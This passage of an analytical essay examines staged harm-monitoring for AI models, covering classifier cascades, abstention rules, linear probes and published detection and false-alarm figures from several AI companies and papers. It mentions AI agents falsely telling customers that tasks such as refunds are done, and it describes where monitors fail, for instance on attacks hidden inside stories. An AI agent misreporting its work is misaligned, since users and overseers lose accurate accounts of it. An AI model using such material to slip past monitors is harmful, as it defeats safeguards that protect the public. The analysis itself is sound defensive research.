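A company might also use the same model for the second stage, with different instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how changing the system prompt affects refusals. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, ask about unclear intent or answer directly. They then measured separately how well a model tells safe from unsafe requests and how willing it is to refuse at all, since a refusal rate combines the two.

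The prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. For a model with a typical ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, the average shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. A company could get much the same result by lowering a threshold. Differences between models in this ability were far larger than any difference between prompts.

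The prompts in that test gave general priorities. Xu's instruction to compare a stated value with the kind of value requested was more specific, and it did improve accuracy greatly. A second stage can therefore benefit from instructions to check for a specific clue that the first stage missed, if the text contains one.

### A second stage with new evidence

Now give the second stage something that the text doesn't contain. Suppose the company finds a signal in account records, perhaps a pattern of earlier requests, that is present for 90% of the harmful flaw analyses and 5% of the harmless ones. The system flags every plainly harmful output, and every flaw analysis that has the signal:

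| | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text only, flaw analyses let through | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Text only, flaw analyses flagged | 1,000 | 399,600 | 0.25% |
| Text and account signal | 960 | 19,980 | 4.6% |

Detection rises from 60% to 96%. Total variation distance (TV) rises from 0.6 to 0.94, which raises the ceiling on balanced accuracy to 97%, and this system reaches that ceiling.

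With the signal, flagging still produces 19,980 false alarms to catch 360 more harmful outputs, or 55.5 for each. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 55.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Without the signal, flagging the analyses made sense only above a ratio of 999. A company that blocks outputs automatically might find both ratios too high, while one that only asks a person to look at the account might accept the lower one.

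A second signal of the same strength could cut false alarms further. If it were independent of the first within each class, requiring both would catch 324 of the 400 harmful analyses and flag 999 harmless ones. Overall detection would be 92.4% and precision 48%. Independence is again doubtful, since an intruder with a stolen account might escape both signals.

The first stage also has to escalate the right cases. A first monitor that minimises its own errors lets every flaw analysis through, because 999 in 1,000 are harmless. The account signal would then never be used, and detection would stay at 60%. For the signal to help, the first stage must escalate all 400,000 analyses, which make up 40% of the traffic. The check on account records therefore has to use few resources per case, however accurate it is.

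### Abstention

Some classifiers have a third option besides "harmful" and "harmless", which is to give no verdict and hand the case on. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use it in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong verdict cost 1 and an abstention cost c. A verdict on a case with probability η of harm is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η) at best, so abstaining is cheaper whenever that exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule for two classes as three cases:

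- flag if η is above 1 − c;
- let through if η is below c;
- abstain if η is in between.

When c is 0.2, a monitor flags cases that are more than 80% likely to be harmful, lets through those below 20%, and passes the rest to the second stage. In the balanced 1,000-output example, it abstains on the 400 flaw analyses, where η is 0.5, and decides the other 600 without error, so its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides, is 60%. Raising coverage to 100% means guessing on the analyses and making 200 errors. Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between coverage and error, but only if η is known exactly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes exact knowledge of η as impossible in practice.

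The rule behaves differently when harm is rare. In the million-output example, η for a flaw analysis is 0.001, far below 0.2, so the monitor confidently classifies every flaw analysis as harmless and lets it through. A triage system that escalates scores near 0.5 would do the same and miss 400 harmful outputs.

This can change when misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, letting a flaw analysis through does, on average, half as much harm as a false alarm, and flagging it does about as much harm as one. Abstaining is then the best choice if it does less than half the harm of a false alarm.

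That calculation treats an abstention as the end of the matter, with a fixed cost. In triage somebody still has to decide the case, and may get it wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for this situation. If an error costs 1, the first classifier should escalate a case only when

P(second is right) − P(first is right) > cost of the second check.

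The first classifier's uncertainty is not enough to justify escalating a case, because the second classifier must also be more likely to get it right. On the balanced flaw analyses, each classifier is right half the time, so escalation gains nothing. Yet a system that escalates its least confident cases would send on exactly those. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe the same failure when data labels are randomly wrong, and another when the second classifier is good at only some cases. For example, a monitor trained on chemistry may not help with computer code that the first classifier is unsure about.

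With the account signal, the second check would be right about 92.5% of the time on balanced flaw analyses, 42.5 percentage points better than chance. Escalating a case is then worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 42.5% of the harm from one error.

### Why monitors abstain on the wrong cases

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse how well classifiers choose the cases to abstain on. They start from an ideal classifier that abstains on every case it would get wrong before any it would get right. If it would be right on a share a of all cases, it makes no errors at any coverage (the share of cases it answers) up to a. At a higher coverage v, its accuracy is a/v. A classifier that is 80% accurate on all cases would ideally be perfect at 80% coverage and 89% accurate at 90% coverage.

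Real classifiers fall short of this, and Rabanser and Papernot bound the shortfall by a sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, which is the ambiguity that remains among the cases the classifier decides;
- approximation error, because the classifier's verdicts are worse than the best ones possible;
- ranking error, because its confidence puts cases in the wrong order;
- sampling error, from measuring on limited data;
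- a remainder for imperfect training and for traffic that differs from the training data.

In the 1,000-output example, the best monitor is 80% accurate. At 80% coverage it classifies the 600 plain outputs and 200 of the flaw analyses, and gets half of those analyses right. Its accuracy is therefore 700 in 800, or 87.5%, where the ideal is 100%. The entire 12.5-point shortfall is Bayes noise, because the evidence available to the monitor can't distinguish the analyses it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.

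Ranking error is avoidable, but the usual calibration of a monitor's scores doesn't remove it. This calibration turns scores into better probabilities without changing their order, so at a given coverage the classifier abstains on the same cases. In tests on photographs sorted into 100 classes, rescaling the scores made the stated confidence more accurate but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changed the order of the cases.

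The shortfall also grew as test images differed more from the training images, and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence. This is a concern for harm monitors because attackers look for requests unlike anything in the training data. The main experiments used artificial data and images, and the analysis weights all errors equally.

### Better readers and new evidence

Many triage systems send the monitor's doubtful cases to a human reviewer. If the reviewer sees only the text the monitor saw, she can help only by reading it better, for instance by recognising a chemical's trade name. If she flags the intruders' flaw analyses more often than the testers' in a large enough sample, the texts must have differed in a way the monitor did not detect.

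A company may not know whether its reviewers add anything to its classifier's judgments. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a test that starts with cases that "look the same" to a predictive algorithm. If experts' judgments still predict the outcome within such a group, the experts are adding something. The researchers found that human judgment could improve predictions on some identifiable cases even where algorithms did better on average.

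*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that conclusions about human expertise depend on which algorithms the experts are compared with. An expert who separates cases that a few simple monitors cannot may just be a better reader. If no function of the text could separate the cases, she must be using information from outside the text. A company could test whether its reviewers rely on account data by hiding it from half of them. The test also needs records of actual misuse, not more opinions about the text.

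The possible additions differ in which look-alike cases they can separate:

| Second stage adds | Could it separate the shop's tester from the intruder? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A better reader | No, the text is identical | Helps only with overlooked clues |
| Context, such as other files or an agent's commands | Yes, if it reveals whose system is the target | Users choose much of what it contains |
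| Account history | Yes, if their past behaviour differs | New accounts have none, and an intruder can act normally |
| A second run | No, both runs produce the same kind of analysis | Finds only harm in the system's own behaviour, such as data leaks |
| A clarifying question | Only if the intruder answers badly | He can copy a legitimate answer |
| Verified identity | Yes, if the intruder cannot get verified | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |

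A clarifying question takes the least effort of these checks and may still stop careless misuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested prompts that told models to ask when a user's intent was unclear. Models given these prompts were no better at refusing the right requests, but the test scored only their response to the original request, before the user's reply could add any evidence.

The kinds of information a second stage can add also differ in how long they take to get. A monitor can look up an account's history while the model is still writing, but checking an organisation's credentials may take days. A company that wants to use verified identity in the second stage therefore has to do the verification before the request arrives.

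## Measured results of staged triage

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of staged triage. Cunningham and colleagues built four versions of a monitor meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid attackers to try to get past each one. In the table, a serious hole is a single attack strategy that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Compute is the amount of computation needed to run the monitor, scaled so that the older pair of classifiers is 100.

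| Version | What it reads | Compute | Serious holes | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older pair | Request and answer separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, one stage | Whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Whole exchange | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Whole exchange and activations | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

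Reading the whole exchange raised compute by half, but the rate of serious vulnerabilities was about half as high, as was the number of refusals. The two-classifier version then cut compute by a factor of 5.4 and left vulnerabilities and refusals almost unchanged, so any gain from staging was in compute. A newer second-stage model that uses less compute accounts for a factor of 3 of that reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for staging and other engineering changes.

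In the two-classifier version, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. Its threshold is low enough to flag the vast majority of Anthropic's recorded attacks, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. The final version's first stage is a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

The reported 40-fold reduction in compute is for the final version relative to the one-stage exchange classifier. The newer model accounts for the same factor of 3, and staging, the probe and other engineering changes account for the remaining factor of about 13. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

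Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system, and the older pair in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall must have some cause other than staging or wider reading. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries, but it also includes queries that were correctly flagged.

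The evidence that staging did not weaken detection is limited because the attackers found so few holes. The rates for one stage and two stages are almost equal, but with two holes against five, the true two-stage rate could be from one-sixth to ten times the one-stage rate. The final version's single hole is also weak evidence of improvement, because at the older pair's rate, attackers would find at most one hole in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

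The evidence for reading the whole exchange is a little stronger. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against the three versions that do so, and 13 in 695,000 against the two older versions. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable about 4.5% of the time. Anthropic changed the protected model, the questions and the payments between some of the tests, so part of the difference may have other causes.

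### Averaging the scores of both stages

Blocking only what both stages flag cannot raise detection, and Anthropic's final version relaxes that rule. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are log-odds, so a positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than not. Suppose the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3. A rule that requires both scores to be positive would let the exchange through. The combined score is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, so a system with a threshold of 0 would block it. An exchange that the probe does not escalate still passes.

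Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar combination against the second-stage classifier alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. They set the thresholds so that both setups had a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

The probe's activations come from the same exchange that the classifier reads, so adding the probe did not change the maximum possible accuracy, and the extra detection came from correcting avoidable errors. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. This may explain why averaging scores worked here, whereas it beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs that Karne tested.

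This test measured the false-alarm rate on general chatbot traffic. The probe raised more false alarms than the classifiers on harmless scientific requests, which are more likely to resemble requests about weapons. Some of the extra detection may therefore come with more false alarms for chemists and biologists.

The compute budgets also differed greatly. No published comparison of harm monitors appears to hold the evidence, the false-alarm rate and the compute all fixed. Such a test might compare a two-stage system with a single classifier that uses the same average compute.

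### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI described a two-tier monitor for biological misuse in its system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use other tools. A fast classifier first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies it as help with weapons, high-risk dual-use work or low-risk general science. The system checks user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

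OpenAI tested the two tiers separately. The topic classifier found 96.0% of biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. On a set of deliberately hard cases, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful ones, and 64.7% of what it flagged was harmful. The set included attacks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk science, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

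The pair's detection rate can't be found by multiplying 96.0% by 83.8%, because the topic classifier's 96.0% covers all biology content. Harmful content may be a tiny part of that, and the classifier could miss much of it and still find 96.0% overall. The pair can catch at most 83.8% of the hard cases, because the first tier can only reduce the number of cases that reach the second.

The false-alarm rate implied by the reasoning monitor's 64.7% precision depends on how many of the hard cases were harmful. If half were, the monitor flagged 46% of the harmless ones, and if a quarter were, it flagged 15%. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, calls the monitor and the model's own safety training "moderately robust" and warns that sophisticated users may do better than these tests suggest.

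This design presumably saves compute, since the reasoning model doesn't have to read conversations about other subjects. OpenAI doesn't report a combined detection rate for the two tiers, or a result for the reasoning model on unscreened traffic to compare it with.

For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations on sensitive subjects. According to OpenAI's preview card for the model, they can stop an unsafe answer during generation. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, writes that a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it, and that the two-tier monitor now covers cybersecurity as well as biology.

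OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Lowering the threshold for blocking would raise this figure even if the monitors were no better at telling attackers from defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

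### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has published separate error rates for harmless requests that resemble attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors of requests, not outputs, for signs of cyberattacks. The probes use activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the competing monitors are Gemini models with written instructions. The table compares the probe they selected for further tests with two of those models:

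| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding | False alarms, harmless security requests | Misses, plain attacks | Misses, attacks inside a story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

The probe has a balanced accuracy of 92% on plain attacks and harmless security requests, so the total variation (TV) distance between those two sets is at least about 0.85. The sets are much easier to separate than the tester and the intruder in the shop example. The harmless set includes requests to review code for vulnerabilities as part of secure development. Security experts labelled these requests from their wording, so an intruder who sent one would get the same label as the tester.

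The staged version uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to a Gemini model. Both stages take the same request as input. With about 8% of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone. The system could also match or slightly beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than any gain in accuracy.

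Past a certain point, sending more requests to the language model, Flash, made the results worse. This fits Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule that escalation helps only where the second stage is more likely to be right than the first. Flash had fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary coding but twice as many on harmless security requests, so sending it every case would also add false alarms on those security requests.

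The error in these comparisons is a weighted average. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a miss 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security request 2. These weights suit a company that wants to leave ordinary programmers alone, but the average can fall even if the system gets worse at separating defenders from attackers. The main results for the staged system give this average, not the error rate on each kind of request.

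Staging may also do little to improve detection of attacks hidden in a story. Flash caught about 79% of them and the probe about 58%, but Flash can correct the probe's misses only when the probe had low confidence.

### Choosing the cases to escalate

The value of passing uncertain cases to a second stage depends on how well that stage handles them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested ResponseGuard, a small monitor that reads a request, the model's answer and any image together. ResponseGuard misclassified 17.2% of benchmark cases. When it declined to classify the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%.

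Most of the errors fall in the declined half, where ResponseGuard's error rate must be 28.9% for the two halves to average 17.2%. A second stage therefore lowers the total error only if it is wrong on fewer than 28.9% of those harder cases. A perfect second stage would reduce the total to 2.75%, and random guessing would raise it to 27.75%.

Na suggests a slower reasoning model or a person for this role but did not test either. One possible candidate, a guard that writes out its reasoning, had discouraging results. It took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.07 seconds for ResponseGuard, and was slightly less accurate on answers (an F1 of 76.6 against 77.3). When Na had the guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases. The guard could still do better on the declined half, since overall averages don't show where each monitor makes its mistakes.

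The reasoning guard would also make a poor first stage. Its scores were almost all 0 or 1, so a company could not use them to find the uncertain cases. ResponseGuard's scores varied more, and it was less confident where it made more mistakes, such as on images. When it declined to classify half the cases, its error fell from 20.1% to 8.4% on images and from 15.3% to 4.1% on text.

Many commercial guards give only a verdict, with no confidence score. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, therefore used a separate model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. The predictor receives the input and the verdict. They tested it on three guards and 13 public datasets, each time on a dataset that had played no part in preparing the predictor:

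| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Best predictor's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

Each verdict is either "flag" or "do not flag", so a company can reverse any verdict it expects to be wrong. After these reversals, the guard's accuracy equals the predictor's accuracy. The predictor received no new evidence about the input, so much of the guards' error on these datasets was avoidable.

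The best predictor in each case was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. Faulkner and colleagues compared it with always trusting the guard, but not with having GPT-5.4 classify the inputs itself. GPT-5.4 may be a better monitor than the guard, in which case the guard's verdict adds little. The gains were also uneven, and for Qwen3Guard the best predictor improved on the guard in only 6 of the 13 datasets.

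Smaller predictors that output a probability were less accurate but could rank the verdicts. With the best rankings, a company could accept 24% to 36% of a guard's verdicts, and at most 10% of the accepted ones would be wrong. It would have to send the remaining 64% to 76% to another monitor, which would use up most of the savings from staging. These datasets contain far more attacks than normal traffic does, so that share might be lower in practice.

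The predicted probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar data, where even the best predictor's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank verdicts and suggest sending the doubtful ones to a stronger monitor, but they did not test that second stage.

### When the costlier monitor is less accurate

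A larger model does not always make a better second stage. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI agents that tell a customer a task, such as a refund, is done when the database shows that it is not. These are task failures rather than harmful requests, but the monitoring problem is similar.

Advani trained a simple detector on word patterns and compared it with language models that judged the transcripts. When each flagged 5% of cases, the detector found 51% of the false claims and the best judge found 6%. When each flagged 10%, the detector found 72% and the best judge found 13%.

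The comparison is less direct than it looks, because the share of false claims in each test follows from the published rates:

share of false claims = share flagged × precision / detection rate.

This works out to 5% × 72% / 51%, or about 7%, for the detector and 5% × 56% / 6%, or about 47%, for the judge. Advani had tested the judges on a smaller set with nearly as many false claims as genuine successes. On such a set, even a perfect judge that flags 5% of cases can find only about 11% of the false claims.

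The gap remains after correcting for the difference in case mix. If the ratio of the judge's detection rate to its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the judge would find about 7% of false claims on the detector's mix of cases. That estimate is rough because it rests on about ten flagged transcripts. AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, is also higher for the detector (0.83) than for the best judge (0.64).

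Confident closing messages influenced the judges' verdicts. The detector could have had an unfair advantage here, because Advani used wording in those messages to label the false claims. But the detector also outperformed the judges on a second benchmark, where the labels came from a database field and the detector used only the agent's sequence of tool calls. Its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge. All of the judges are now well behind the best models.

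Advani tested the detector and the judges as alternatives, not in sequence. Using such a judge as a second stage could reject many of the detector's correct flags. When the detector flags 10% of cases, half of its flags are correct. If the judge then confirmed 60% of the correct flags and 50% of the false alarms, detection would fall from 72% to 43%, while precision would rise only from 50% to 55%.

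Averaging the detector's and judge's scores would be safer than giving the judge a veto. An average that weighted the detector three times as heavily as the judge raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. However, when Advani trained the detector on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC was no higher than 0.70, so a company would need labelled examples from its own service.

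In other cases, the signal that takes less computation is much weaker. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems for mistakes. With a false-alarm rate near 30%, a separate verification model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The solving model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, caught only about 50%. A system that used those probabilities as its first stage would miss about half of the wrong solutions before the verification model could check them.

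### Added context and pooled transcripts

Anthropic's exchange classifier is still the best evidence that context can help distinguish harmful outputs from benign ones that look similar, since it reads an answer in coded language together with the request that explains the code. But it is also a larger model, which may explain some of the improvement. Running one classifier on the same exchanges with and without the request would separate the two effects.

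Advani gave some judges the full specification of what the agent was supposed to do. Compared with reading the transcript alone, this raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.576 to 0.632 and that of GPT-4o from 0.488 to 0.529, but did not change that of Llama 3.3 70B. The improvement is small, perhaps because the judges still had to work out from the transcript whether the agent had done what it claimed. The database would show that directly, much as the stored true value did in Xu's test of data leaks.

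Faulkner and colleagues replaced each text's numerical summary with a noisy string of ones and zeros, for customers whose inputs must stay private even from other models. The small predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 59% for Granite Guardian and from 71% to 67% for Qwen3Guard, but rose from 70% to 72% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Because the replacement removes information, it cannot raise the accuracy ceiling, so that increase must come from chance or from easier training.

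Pooling evidence across many transcripts could help distinguish harmful users from benign ones who look the same in any single conversation, provided that their behaviour differs over time. This approach may suit biological misuse, because OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months, leaving many conversations to examine together. The company uses automated systems and human experts to find and ban such users, and tries to stop them from returning under other accounts.

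OpenAI has published no detection or false-alarm rates for this account-level review, and no error rates for its verified-access programmes. Measuring the benefit of pooling conversations would require accounts whose users' intentions investigators had established. The same monitor could score each account twice, once from single conversations and once from the whole history, flagging the same share of harmless accounts each time.
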